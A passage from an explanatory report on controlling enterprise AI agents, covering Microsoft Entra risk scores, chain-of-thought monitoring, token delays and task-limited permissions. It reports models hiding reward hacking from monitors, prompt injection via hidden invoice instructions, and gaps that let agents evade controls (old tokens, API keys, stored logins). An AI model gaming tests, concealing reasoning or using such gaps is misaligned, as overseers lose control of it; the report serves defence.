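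If the two alerts are independent, the Purview alert multiplies the odds by 20 again, which makes them 400 to 199, or about 67 per cent. But suppose Entra raised its alert because the agent requested access to a payroll file, and Purview raised its alert because the agent opened that same file. Anyone who knew about the Entra alert could have predicted the Purview one, so it adds no evidence and the probability remains at 9 per cent.

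| How the Purview alert relates to the Entra alert | Further effect on the odds | Probability that the agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats the same fact | × 1 | 9% |
| It overlaps but adds something | × 3 | 23% |
| It is independent | × 20 | 67% |

The same two alerts can therefore mean that an agent is probably fine or that it is probably compromised. A company that stopped agents at 50 per cent would stop this one only in the last case.

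Alerts from Microsoft's products can look independent when they share a source. Purview passes its signals about agents to Defender, so a combined score that drew on both could count one event twice. Entra can mark an agent as risky because its user is risky, in which case the agent's alert and the user's alert have the same source. Perhaps most often, one innocent change will set off several products at once. If the finance director asks the expense agent to look into travel allowances paid through payroll, the agent will request an unfamiliar resource, open sensitive data and contact a new server. Entra, Purview and Defender could all react to that single request.

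In its guidance on users, Microsoft is more optimistic and considers a false positive unlikely when several types of alert come from different products. This is reasonable because each product detects only part of what happens, and an attacker who avoids one may be caught by another. But the reasoning fails when the products detect the same event from different places, so a careful method would group alerts by the action that caused them before adding them up.

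A scoring system could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate risk by using only the highest score from any product, which is how Microsoft treats levels across a user's linked accounts. In the example, that rule gives 9 per cent in every row. It never counts the same evidence twice, but it would miss the case in which two independent alerts make a compromise more likely than not.

The absence of an alert is evidence of lower risk only if the agent is being monitored. Suppose the Purview alert appears for 80 per cent of compromised agents and 4 per cent of healthy ones, which is the same factor of 20. If Purview monitors the agent and raises no alert, the probability that the agent is compromised falls from 9 per cent after the Entra alert to about 2 per cent. If nobody has added the agent to a Purview policy, the probability should stay at 9 per cent. A system that treats both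 cases as "no alerts" would give its lowest scores to the agents it observes least. Many agents in the registry send little or no activity data, so a score should indicate how much evidence it is based on.

### Measuring a departure from intent

Microsoft claims that the score tracks drift from what the user or organisation intended, which goes well beyond counting alerts. Software can't measure intent directly, so it has to infer it from other data.

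Suppose a manager asks the expense agent why travel costs rose in March, and the agent opens the payroll file. The action is unusual because the agent has never opened payroll before. But the manager's question is also unusual, and some travel allowances may be paid with salaries, so a good human analyst might have opened the same file. A baseline of past behaviour measures departure from habit, which overlaps only partly with departure from intent.

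Another standard is the agent's written purpose. If its registry entry and its developer's instructions describe an agent that "checks expense claims", using payroll data looks outside its purpose. But people write such descriptions quickly and rarely think of every legitimate case, so a strict description makes ordinary work look like drift. A vague description avoids this problem but allows nearly anything.

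The user's request is closer to what someone wants at that moment, but users and organisations can want different things. An employee who is about to join a competitor might ask an agent to summarise every client contract. An agent that complied would do exactly what the user intended but act against the organisation's intent. Microsoft's phrase "user or organisation" covers both but leaves unclear which prevails.

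Some departures involve no unusual action. An agent that clears a backlog of complaints by closing them all unanswered uses the right tool in the right system, and it closes complaints every day. Somebody would have to check the outcome to catch this, perhaps by sampling closed complaints to see whether the customers got replies. None of the six kinds of signal obviously includes that check.

A language model could try to make these judgements by reading the request, the instructions and the agent's actions, then rating how well they fit together. This is probably the most promising approach, because the task is largely to understand language and context. But an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can address some of them to the judging model. And if the judge runs on the same model as the agent, the two may make the same mistakes, so alerts would again not be independent. In October,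 Nadella (2026) recommended in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that models test one another, but warned of "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another. He also wrote that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work.

Microsoft comes close to conceding that it cannot yet measure intent well. According to Lagonsin, the company says that current security tools can observe what agents do, but that judging whether an action fits the intent of a task will require greater transparency into the models. Riley likewise reports Gallot's view that future controls should explain why an agent acts. If current controls cannot do this, today's score most likely infers intent from indirect signs such as unusual access, sensitive data and broken rules. These signs are worth tracking, but a low risk score based on them would not show that an agent is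 doing what the buyer wants.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Microsoft wants transparency into the reasoning behind a model's decisions as well as its inputs and outputs. Many current models write out a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before they act. If the expense agent's chain of thought contained a plan to secretly copy the payroll file, a monitor could raise the agent's score before it copied anything.

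Nadella calls access to this text "a non-negotiable" and rejects the idea that models might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Microsoft has to ask for access because other companies build many of the models its customers use. In mid-2025, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave most customers only a summary of their newest models' reasoning.

How useful the access would be depends on whether the written reasoning matches what the model is actually doing. Nadella acknowledges that chain-of-thought transparency is not "sufficient or dependable" because nobody yet knows how to make models' outputs consistently faithful. Experiments from 2025 support him but also give some reason for optimism.

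Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the more discouraging results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions that included hints to the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave a plausible route to the answer but left out the hint.

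Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reached a more hopeful result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests end early so that its code seemed to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of the cheating, compared with 95 per cent for one that also had access to the model's reasoning.

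The results differ partly because a model can use a hint without writing anything about it, but may need to write down the steps of a complicated cheat to carry them out. Copying a payroll file unnoticed seems more like the programming tasks than the quiz, which favours Microsoft's request. However, both experiments used models that are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do more without writing it down.

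The choice between the two figures matters a great deal for a risk score. Suppose the agent with a 9 per cent chance of being compromised shows clean reasoning, and that a monitor wrongly flags the reasoning of 1 per cent of healthy agents. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of compromised agents, clean reasoning lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent, where it was before any alert. If it catches only 25 per cent, the probability falls only to about 7 per cent. Suspicious reasoning would be strong evidence in either case. A score could therefore reasonably rise sharply after suspicious reasoning and fall only slightly after clean reasoning, at least until there is better evidence about the particular model.

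Baker and colleagues also found that when they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The same could happen if a model provider trained its agents to earn low risk scores from Microsoft by penalising any reasoning that raised them. The scores would improve, but the reasoning would no longer be a useful guide to the agents' behaviour.

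## How a change in risk changes an agent's access

A higher risk score restricts an agent only when a system refuses one of its requests. In Microsoft's design, that system is usually Entra, which can refuse to issue an access token. The way an ordinary request works determines which requests the controls can block and explains most of the delay before they take effect.

### One request from start to finish

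Suppose the French expense agent is working overnight under its own identity and needs to read a claim.

1. The agent's software requests a token from Entra and names the claims system as the resource it wants to reach.
2. Entra checks the blueprint's credential and identifies the French agent as the subject, meaning the party the token is for.
3. Entra finds the Conditional Access rules that cover this subject and this resource, and compares the agent's current risk level with them.
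4. If a rule blocks the request, Entra issues no token and writes the reason in the sign-in log. Otherwise it issues one.
5. The agent sends the token to the claims system along with its request. The claims system checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, then uses the permissions inside to decide whether to release the claim.
6. When the token expires, the agent requests another, and Entra goes through the rules again.

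According to Microsoft's June 2026 guide *Conditional Access for agent identities*, each token has exactly one subject and one resource. An agent that has been reading claims therefore can't use the same token in a separate payroll system. It has to go back to Entra for another token, and a rule there can stop it.

But "resource" here means a whole application that the company has registered in Entra, and one application can hold many files. If the finance department keeps claims and payroll in two folders on the same SharePoint site, one token may give the agent access to both, and Entra would receive no new request when the agent moved between them. Only SharePoint's own permissions, or a data control such as Purview's, could then keep the agent out of the payroll folder.

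A token also does not prove that the agent should have access to the resource. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* (2026), a set of engineering notes for a research prototype, reports that Entra by default lets any service principal request a token for any resource, without checking what it is allowed to do there. Agent identities derive from service principals, so a custom payroll tool that checks only whether a token is genuine could admit agents that nobody meant to let in.

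### Rules that can only block

The simplest risk rule for agents blocks an agent from every resource if its risk is high. Microsoft supplies this rule as a ready-made template. In March 2026, risk was the only condition an administrator could use for agents, and blocking was the only response. In June, blocking was still the only response for agents that use their own identity or their own user account. Conditional Access can let people avoid a block by passing a check, such as confirming a sign-in on their phone, but an agent can't pass such checks because it has no phone or fingerprint.

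The subject of the token determines which rule applies, so the same agent can fall under different rules depending on how it gets its access.

| How the agent gets access | Whom the rule must name | Risk that the rule can use | Possible responses, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | The user | The user's risk or the sign-in's | Allow, limit, block, or ask the user for more proof |
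| As itself | The agent identity or its blueprint | The agent's | Block |
| Through its own user account | All agents acting as users | The agent's | Block |

The first row leaves a gap. When an agent acts on behalf of the finance director, the director is the subject of the token, and Microsoft tells administrators to assign the rule to users rather than the agent. The risk conditions the guide names for this case are also based on the user's risk. A company could therefore turn on the template for high-risk agents and still have a high-risk agent keep working, because it is using a low-risk director's permissions. Dynamic Conditional Access may close this gap, but a buyer should test it with an agent that acts for a user, since that is the most common arrangement.

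The rule in the third row covers all agents with user accounts. In June, an administrator could not limit it to some of them by group or label. A rule for agent identities doesn't cover these accounts, so a company needs both rules.

Buying a licence does not create any of these rules. From July 2026, Microsoft added Conditional Access for agents to Agent 365 and E7 automatically, but Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) told customers that the change would leave their policies as they were. Without a rule, Entra allows every token request from an agent. Microsoft describes the result in its own security recommendations: "The logs say 'compromised' while the resource still says 'yes.'" (The June guide contains a sentence that seems to promise the opposite, that Entra blocks access to any resource a policy doesn't mention. It probably describes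 a company that has already written a rule to block everything it hasn't approved.)

Such a rule is worth writing because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. An administrator can label agents and resources, such as "Finance" for an agent and "Restricted" for a payroll system, and then block every agent whose label doesn't match. The rule automatically covers new agents with the right label. If payroll is its own application in Entra, the rule would block the expense agent whatever its score. Entra also has a report-only mode, which records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it. A company that isn't sure which agents use payroll could run the rule in that mode through a month-end before enforcing it.

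Conditional Access doesn't apply when a blueprint requests a token to create new agent identities. It also doesn't apply in organisations that use security defaults, the basic protections Microsoft provides to customers who haven't written their own rules. Many small organisations rely on these defaults.

### What Dynamic Conditional Access adds

Blocking an agent is a poor response to moderate suspicion. Administrators who must choose a threshold for blocking will probably leave it at "high", because at "medium" one odd request can halt work such as the month-end close. An agent at medium risk then keeps all its access.

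Dynamic Conditional Access is meant to curb an agent's risky actions during a task without necessarily ending the work, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026). An agent may start an authorised job and then read untrusted material or go beyond the assignment, which makes its original access too broad. Digital Matters lists the responses that Microsoft described: removing the agent's ability to change things but letting it read; narrowing the data, resources and network paths it can use; shortening or revoking temporary access; and holding higher-impact actions until a verified person approves them. In the most severe response, the company isolates or stops the agent.

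Microsoft's launch material lists the responses but gives little detail on how they work, and refusing a token can't produce all of them. To remove write access, for example, Entra could issue the next token with permission to read claims but not change them, provided the claims system has separate permissions for the two. Some applications have a single permission for both, so the agent would have to keep or lose both.

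Narrowing the data is harder, because Entra's rules work on whole applications. SharePoint or Purview has to enforce limits on individual folders, such as allowing an agent into the claims folder but not the payroll folder next to it. Network limits need a component that handles the agent's traffic, such as Entra's network service or the sandbox the agent runs in. Temporary access has to come from a system that can end it early. One candidate is Privileged Identity Management, the system for time-limited roles, which Microsoft extended to application roles and AI agents in a preview at Ignite. Approvals need a component that can hold an action while a person reviews it, which a token can't do. Stopping an agent depends on the system that runs it.

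Each response works only where the component it depends on is present. An agent on Microsoft's platform that reads Microsoft 365 files could plausibly be subject to all of the responses. An agent on another company's platform gets only the Conditional Access policies that Microsoft calls "supported", and a customer would need to find out which responses that includes for each platform.

### An expense agent moves up the scale

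The scores (out of 100) and rules in this example are invented, because Microsoft has published no thresholds for these responses. The French agent normally reads claims and receipts, marks claims as approved, and emails employees about missing receipts. It uses its own identity. One night an invoice contains a hidden instruction to collect salary records.

| Risk score | What has happened | Rule | Access that remains |
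|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary work | None applies | Read and update claims, read receipts and shared finance folders, send email |
| 40 | The agent opens its first payroll file | Above 30, remove write access | Read everything as before, but change nothing and send no email |
| 60 | It opens 50 more payroll files | Above 50, limit data and network | Read claims and receipts, with no payroll and no outside websites |
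| 70 | It looks for payroll data in an archive it may use until Friday | Above 65, end temporary access | Read current claims and receipts only |
| 80 | Defender finds the hidden instruction | Above 75, require approval for confidential files | Read ordinary claims, and confidential ones after a person approves |
| 95 | It tries to send the salary records to an unfamiliar site | Above 90, stop the agent | None |

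The network limit blocks the last attempt, so in this version the salary records stay inside the company, but the agent has still read 51 payroll files it should not have opened.

Removing write access first was the wrong step here, because stealing data requires only reading it. It would have been right if the agent had started to change suppliers' bank details, since that fraud requires changing a record. An agent that can't write may still be able to send information out, for example by requesting a web page whose address contains a salary figure, which many systems treat as an ordinary read. A company worried about leaks would do better to restrict data and network access when the score reaches 30, and restrict writing later. The best response depends on whether suspicious reading or suspicious writing raised the score, and a rule that uses only the score doesn't take that into account.

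Approval also comes oddly late in the sequence. When the agent's score reaches 80 in the example, it has no write access left, so there are few important actions for a person to approve. Approval makes more sense as a replacement for the first response, so that the agent may still propose marking a claim as approved and a person confirms the change before it takes effect. Microsoft's list doesn't appear to require the order in the table, so a company may be able to arrange it differently.

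The restrictions could also raise the score. Entra ID Protection treats failed attempts to reach unauthorised resources as a sign of risk. An agent that has just lost write access may not detect the reason and may keep retrying, as software often does after an error. Forty failed attempts to update a claim could look like an intruder probing for access. If the scoring system counts them, a small restriction will lead to a larger one, and a harmless agent could go from 40 to 95 without doing anything new. Microsoft would need to exclude refusals caused by its own restriction, or send the agent a clear message that it has lost the permission and should stop. A buyer can test this easily by removing write access from a healthy agent and watching its score for an hour.

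The main attraction of graded responses is that an agent can continue some of its work after a false alarm. Suppose the finance director had asked a question about travel allowances and there was no hidden instruction. At a risk score of 40, the agent could still have finished its analysis and shown it to the director, whereas a rule that blocked the agent would have ended the job. But an agent that loses write access partway through a batch may leave 30 claims approved and 20 untouched, and somebody has to know where it stopped.

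When an administrator marks an agent as safe, this clears its risk, and risk-based rules should stop applying to it. A disabled agent gets no new tokens, but its roles, group memberships and permissions stay in the directory. Microsoft warns that re-enabling the agent restores every permission without fresh approval. If excessive permissions caused the incident, the company should remove them while the agent is still disabled.

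### How long an old token keeps working

Microsoft says it aims to enforce access decisions "in real time across every identity and session". This is difficult because Entra checks the rules when it issues a token, and an ordinary token stays valid until it expires.

Entra's ordinary access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Suppose the French agent gets a token for the claims system at 01:00 and its risk jumps to high at 01:10. If it then requests its first token for payroll, Entra refuses, but the claims token still works, perhaps until 02:30. A rule can therefore almost immediately block access to a resource the agent has no token for, while access to resources it was already using can continue until their tokens expire. If claims and payroll share one SharePoint site, the old token covers both and the agent can keep reading salaries.

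Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation lets a resource reject a token before it expires. Entra notifies participating resources when something serious happens to an account. The resource then refuses the next request and sends the agent's software back to Entra, which applies the current rules to the request for a new token.

The feature was first built for human users, and its coverage for them gives some idea of what to expect for agents. Exchange, SharePoint and Teams support it. It is triggered by events that include an account being deleted or disabled, a password change, an administrator ending all of a user's sessions, and a user's risk rising to high. As of 2025, SharePoint responded to most of these events but not to a change in user risk, which is a serious gap for a company that keeps its payroll files there. Microsoft allows for a delay of up to 15 minutes while an event reaches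 the resource. Only a change of network location takes effect immediately, because the resource can check it without waiting for a message.

The version Microsoft documented for software accounts in 2025 was narrower. It covered requests to Microsoft Graph and was triggered when an account was disabled, deleted or at high risk. The client software also has to declare that it can handle an early rejection, so developers of custom agents have to add that support.

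It isn't clear how much of this applies to agent identities. Microsoft's June guide mentions Continuous Access Evaluation as an event that makes Entra check its rules again, but doesn't list which resources support it for agents or give a maximum delay. Customers testing the preview should check which resources support it and measure the delay.

Continuous Access Evaluation can also prolong an agent's access. Because resources can reject a token at any time, Entra makes tokens last longer, and Microsoft gives their lifetime as 24 hours for software accounts. If the event never arrives, or none of the listed triggers occurs, the agent keeps its access for far longer than with an ordinary token. This matters a great deal for graded responses because, if only high risk triggers an early check, an agent that rises from low to medium risk could keep write access for the rest of the day. Dynamic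 Conditional Access needs either triggers for the lower risk levels too or much shorter token lifetimes, and Microsoft's June guide describes neither.

The research prototype uses a faster design, in which a small program called a sidecar runs next to each agent and checks every request. The sidecar keeps a copy of the rules for a short time, so when an administrator blocks all agents, existing sessions end within 30 to 60 seconds. This figure is for the prototype, not Entra.

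An agent can do a lot during any of these delays. In the interview *SailPoint CEO Mark McClain* (Alspach, 2026), McClain spoke of AI moving "thousands" of times faster than people, but he sells identity software and wasn't reporting a measurement. A much smaller difference is enough to show the problem, so the table assumes that an agent opens one file every two seconds and a person opens one a minute.

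| How the restriction reaches the resource | Longest delay | Files an agent could open | Files a person could open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check on every request, as in the prototype | 60 seconds | 30 | 1 |
| Continuous Access Evaluation, as documented for people | 15 minutes | 450 | 15 |
| Expiry of an ordinary token | 90 minutes | 2,700 | 90 |
| Expiry of a 24-hour token, if no event arrives | 24 hours | 43,200 | 1,440 |

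Fifteen minutes was a sensible target for employees, but an agent may be able to copy a medium-sized company's whole payroll in that time.

All of these delays start only when the risk level changes, and detection takes time as well. In March, all of Entra's risk detections for agents ran offline, meaning that Entra analysed the activity afterwards. If a detection takes six hours, an agent working at the same speed opens 10,800 files before its score changes. Waiting for an ordinary token to expire adds up to 2,700 more, for a total of 13,500. Continuous Access Evaluation adds at most 450, for a total of 11,250. Cutting the enforcement delay from 90 minutes to 15 therefore reduces the total by only a sixth. Microsoft's newer signals may be much quicker. If detection took ten seconds, the agent would open nearly all the files during the enforcement delay, so a company needs to know both delays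 to tell which one matters more.

AdminDroid describes a button in Entra that lets an administrator revoke a risky agent's sessions immediately, without waiting for a rule. Somebody has to read the report and press the button first, which could take much longer than 15 minutes overnight. A resource that never checks back with Entra would also not receive the revocation.

Stopping the agent's software avoids the token problem, because a process that isn't running can't use the tokens it holds. This works well for an agent that is making mistakes or following a planted instruction, but it doesn't stop a thief who has copied a token to another computer. In that case the company has to disable the identity, replace the blueprint's credential, and wait for the remaining tokens to expire or for the resources to reject them.

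### Restricting an agent on an employee's computer

Local agents' access is harder to restrict because they often use the employee's login. Blocking a finance director's account, for example, would stop both the agent and the director.

Microsoft plans to separate the agent's identity from the employee's. Riley reports that the company is extending Agent ID to the local agents it can find, including unknown ones that its sensors detect. An agent with its own identity gets its own tokens, which Entra can refuse while still issuing tokens to the employee. Bradley describes the same arrangement for permissions, where the employee keeps their access and a policy limits the agent separately.

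The separation holds only if the agent uses its own identity. Coding agents run commands, and many command-line tools store the employee's login on the laptop to avoid asking for a password each time. An agent that runs one of these tools gets the employee's access. The same happens if the agent uses a browser in which the director is already signed in. Entra would then issue or accept tokens for the director, and the agent's own risk level wouldn't affect its access.

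Controls on the computer can catch some of this, since Defender can identify which process opened a file or started a program. A sandbox can keep the agent away from the stored logins and limit which sites it contacts. The strongest arrangement runs the agent in a sandbox that contains none of the employee's credentials and requires it to use its own identity for everything else. This is less convenient, because developers like coding agents partly because the agents can use every tool on the machine.

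A buyer can check whether Microsoft's new local controls do what the company promised at Ignite. With a test agent at high risk, the buyer can have it try to open a file through its normal connection, then through a command-line tool that uses the employee's stored login. Both attempts should fail, while the employee should be able to open the file throughout.

### Systems that don't use Entra

Conditional Access protects only resources that rely on Entra for their tokens. Microsoft notes that an agent using an API key, a long password for software, bypasses Entra. If the expense agent uses such a key to pay suppliers through a bank's service, its access to the bank stays the same whether its risk score is 10 or 95.

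Companies can bring some of these connections under control. They can register their own tools, including MCP servers and software from other suppliers, as applications in Entra and configure them to require Entra tokens. For a bank that accepts only its own key, the company can keep the key in a gateway, an intermediate service that requires an Entra token from the agent and then contacts the bank itself. The agent never holds the key, so it can't reach the bank if Entra refuses to issue the token. The gateway can also block payments while still allowing the agent to check a balance, which makes it a good place for graded responses. But it's another system to run, and the keys it holds make it an attractive target for attackers.

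An agent that works inside another company's platform, such as Salesforce, may not need an Entra token, so Entra would have to send Salesforce a message when the agent's risk rises. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, approved final versions of two open standards that cover this kind of message. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation's systems send security events to another's. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as the end of a session, a changed credential, or a move from low to high risk.

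With these standards in place, Entra could send one event about the expense agent, and every subscribed service could act on it within seconds, without a separate integration for each pair of companies. Salesforce could also alert Microsoft if it noticed an agent exporting every customer record, which Microsoft's own products might not detect.

The standards don't require a service to act on a high-risk warning. The service may end the session, restrict it or ignore the warning, and it decides how quickly to respond. The sender and receiver must also agree on which agent the warning is about. Entra identifies the agent by its Agent ID, while Salesforce may identify it by a Salesforce account. Someone has to link the two so that Salesforce can match the warning to the right agent. Automatic Agent IDs for connected platforms should make this easier.

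CAEP also can't express the full set of responses. It can signal that an agent's risk has gone from low to medium, but it has no standard event for "let this agent read invoices but not change them". Each service would have to work out its own equivalent, if its permissions allow one. A mistaken score would spread as quickly as a correct one, so a false alarm in one company's system could cause an agent to lose its access in several other companies' systems.

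A company buying the controls should therefore list every system its most powerful agents can reach and note how the agents authenticate to each one. For each system that accepts Entra tokens, the company should ask how soon a change in risk takes effect and which responses work. For each system that uses keys or its own accounts, the company should ask whether the system accepts shared signals about agents and how it responds to them.

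## Permissions limited to the task

Dynamic Permissions is meant to limit an agent to the access its current task needs, so that a mistaken or manipulated agent has less to misuse even if its risk score never rises. A company that cuts access only after an agent's risk rises leaves the agent with too much access until then.

### How agents end up with too much access

A standing permission is one that an identity holds all the time, even when it doesn't need it. Companies like to give agents standing permissions because the agents then work from the first day and nobody has to think about their access again.

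Microsoft's July 2026 guidance describes how agents tend to end up with more access than their tasks need. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job involves only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so the team grants broader access than it intended and moves on. Pilot projects can be worse, because a team may assign an Owner or Admin role to get the pilot working and never reduce it.

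The expense agent could easily end up with more access than it needs in the same way. Finance lets it read a whole shared site so that it can find receipts. In spring it starts correcting cost codes, so it gets permission to edit files on the site. In summer a clerk takes over the cost codes again, but nobody removes the permission. The agent can now change the payroll files on that site, and an instruction hidden in an invoice could cause it to do so.

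Employees also collect permissions that most of them never use. An agent is more likely to use its extra permissions because it may try whatever it can reach to finish a job, and an attacker can use text to tell it exactly what to try. Sakhnov, Microsoft's deputy security chief for identity, adds in *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents* that agents run continuously with long-lived access, which makes excess permissions and unnoticed misuse more likely.

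Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss risks that come from combining them. An agent that can read salaries is tolerable, and so is one that can email outsiders, but an agent that can do both can leak the payroll. Microsoft's guidance is therefore to analyse an agent's permissions together.

### Dynamic Permissions, step by step

Most access systems have nowhere to record an agent's task. Auth0, which sells identity software, points out that a role can show whether an agent may call a tool, but not whether the call was part of what the user asked for. Dynamic Permissions has to link the call to the user's request. The table compares Microsoft's October description with the closest equivalent a company can configure now, mostly through Privileged Identity Management (PIM), Entra's system for time-limited roles.

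| Step | October description | Nearest available control |
|---|---|---|
| Start with little access | No authority, or the minimum necessary | A PIM setting that prevents standing assignments |
| Define the task | An "approved task" | A written reason or ticket number in a PIM request |
| Turn the task into permissions | Permissions that fit the task | A role that an administrator or developer chose beforehand |
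| Check the limits and grant access | Company rules and the employee's own access set the ceiling | PIM approval rules and custom checks |
| End the access | Access ends with the task | Access ends at a set time |

Bradley and EconoTimes both describe permissions tied to a task, but neither explains how Entra identifies the task. A company could require somebody to declare it, for example by opening a ticket for "check tonight's French expense claims". This is clear and easy to audit, but somebody has to write the ticket. A language model could instead infer the task from the user's request, which is more convenient but easier to get wrong.

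The ceiling is the best-defined part of the design. According to EconoTimes, an agent can't receive authority that its sponsoring employee lacks, and company rules can restrict it further. In the notation of sets:

granted permissions = needed for the task ∩ allowed by company rules ∩ held by the employee

The symbol ∩ means "in both", so a permission has to pass all three tests. Suppose the system decides that the expense agent needs to read claims, update claims, read payroll and approve payments. Company rules keep this agent out of payroll, and the clerk who sponsors it can't approve payments. The agent receives only the two permissions for claims, even though the system overestimated its needs. If the sponsor were the finance director, who can approve payments, the agent would get that permission too. A company that relies on the sponsor's access to limit the agent should therefore avoid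 choosing sponsors for their seniority.

Nair (2026) writes in *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* that permissions can shrink or disappear when a task finishes or changes. Ending access at that point is difficult because Entra needs another system to report that the task is finished, whereas it can track a time limit itself. If the agent makes that report, a manipulated agent could falsely say that it is still working. A fixed time limit is a sensible backstop, although a token already issued may remain valid after the permission behind it ends.

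In the November preview, an administrator groups applications and other resources into a catalogue and turns on "permission remediation", which detects and corrects excessive permissions on the resources it supports. Bradley found a page that lists the affected identities, the type of risk and the state of the repair. An empty list shows only that the current view has no findings, so an administrator should check each resource's status before concluding that its agents don't have excessive permissions.

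The preview also supports separation of duties, the accounting principle that no one person should control a whole transaction. An administrator can write a rule that no identity may hold both the role that creates invoices and the role that approves payments, so a company would use a separate agent for each. Administrators import up to 1,000 rules from a spreadsheet, and each rule names two roles on one resource. That format seems to leave out combinations that span two applications, such as payroll access in one and external email in another. Two agents also provide less separation than two people if the second agent approves whatever the first sends it.

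### What companies can set up today

PIM is the most similar system to Dynamic Permissions already in use. Microsoft explains that it distinguishes between active and eligible roles. An identity can use an active role at any time but must activate an eligible role before using it, and activation may require approval.

Suppose the French expense agent moves old receipts into an archive in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, once a month. An administrator makes it eligible for a role that can write to the archive. When the job starts, the agent's software sends a request that names the role, the resource and a duration. If the company's rules allow it, PIM activates the role within seconds and removes it when the time runs out. The example request in Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* is for ten minutes, whereas a standing role would be usable all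 month.

That comparison slightly overstates PIM's benefit. Anyone who steals the agent's access can send the same request and activate the role whenever they want. A hidden instruction in a receipt takes effect while the agent is running, when the role may already be active. The time limit helps most when activation requires a separate check, and a narrow role helps in every case.

PIM can now run such checks. In *PIM for AI agents*, Chaudhary (2026), an engineer who worked on PIM, explains that a company can require a valid ticket number or a valid code change before an agent gets a role, and use the result to decide whether to approve the request automatically or send it to a person. Microsoft listed these custom checks as generally available on 3 December. A valid ticket shows that somebody asked for something, but not that the agent will do what the ticket describes. If the agent can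 open tickets itself, a valid ticket doesn't even show that somebody else asked. The company should accept only tickets that a different identity created, and check that the requested role fits the type of ticket.

Choosing the right role is less automatic than the launch material suggests. Chaudhary describes "intent-based activation", in which PIM picks the least powerful role that fits the task. In Microsoft's instructions, Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, recommends a role based on a person's stated reason, and the person then has to switch to it and activate it. The instructions for agents don't include a recommendation step. An agent requests an exact role, so somebody has to work out in advance which role each job needs.

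The preview has some other limits:

- **Short jobs:** Nobody can deactivate a role in the first five minutes. An agent that finishes in 20 seconds may keep its access for the rest of that time, enough to open another 140 files at one every two seconds.
- **Cached access:** Some applications remember that an identity had a role and may keep letting it in after PIM has removed the role.
- **Licences:** Each agent that activates an Azure role needs an E7 licence. If Microsoft charges the reported user price of $99 a month, ten agents would cost $11,880 a year, so companies may reserve PIM for their most powerful agents.

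Azure roles would not help much with a claims system that runs outside Azure, but PIM's newer support for application roles, also in preview, could. If the claims system defines an "approver" role in Entra, the agent could hold that role for half an hour each night. "PIM-only mode" can stop administrators from creating standing assignments alongside the temporary ones.

Entra also has some built-in limits. Microsoft blocks agent identities from the most powerful directory roles, including Global Administrator, and from any custom directory role. A careless administrator therefore can't put an agent in charge of the whole directory, but could still give it too much access to files or payments.

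Access packages suit work that continues for weeks or months. A package is a bundle of permissions, with an end date, that an agent can request or an administrator can assign. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025) records Microsoft's description of packages as a way to keep access "intentional, auditable, and time-bound" and to give the same access to many agents with the same job. The expense agents for Britain, France and Spain could share a package for reading claims. *Entitlement Management Access Reviews Create*, on Daily.Entra.News, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that Microsoft no longer labels assigning groups and API permissions to agents as a preview. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) An access package is a standing permission until it expires, so it works best for the minimum that an agent always needs, with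 PIM for the occasional step that needs more.

### A fixed list of tools

Microsoft's July guidance adds a control that works inside the agent's own software. Developers connect the agent to a fixed, approved list of tools, and the agent can't use anything else. In the same guidance, Microsoft asks for explicit lists of permitted high-impact operations, such as deleting or exporting data.

A well-designed tool can be much narrower than a permission. An application might have a single permission that covers every change to a claim, whereas a tool called "approve claim" could change only the status field and reject any amount above €100, so the agent never gets a general way to edit claims. By contrast, allowing a single tool that runs any command on the computer lets the agent do nearly everything the machine can do.

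The list has to be kept in software that the agent can't change. An instruction in the prompt such as "use only these tools" is a request to the model, and a prompt injection can override it. Microsoft also recommends that the systems behind the tools check the agent's role again on every call. If the "approve claim" tool has a bug, the claims system can still reject a payment the agent isn't authorized to make.

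According to the guidance, an agent's identity should stay the same from task to task while its temporary permissions change. This keeps one continuous history for the risk score. It also means roles should match small pieces of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", with separate roles for reading and writing. The guidance gives companies 30 to 90 days to list their agents' identities, remove broad roles and introduce narrower ones before they expand their use of agents. This schedule looks optimistic for a company with thousands of agents.

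### Experiments with permissions written for each task

Research systems go further than Microsoft's current products by writing a new set of permissions for each request. Two of the systems below were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent office tasks, such as handling email or paying bills, and hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads. It measures how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attack succeeds.

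*Progent* (Shi et al., 2025) sets rules for individual tool calls. A rule can, for example, allow a payment tool only for the account the user named. An ordinary program outside the model checks each call against the rules and blocks those that break them. In the first version of the paper, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell from 41.2 to 2.2 per cent. A revised version reported 0 per cent with little loss in completed tasks, and found that language models could also write effective rules.

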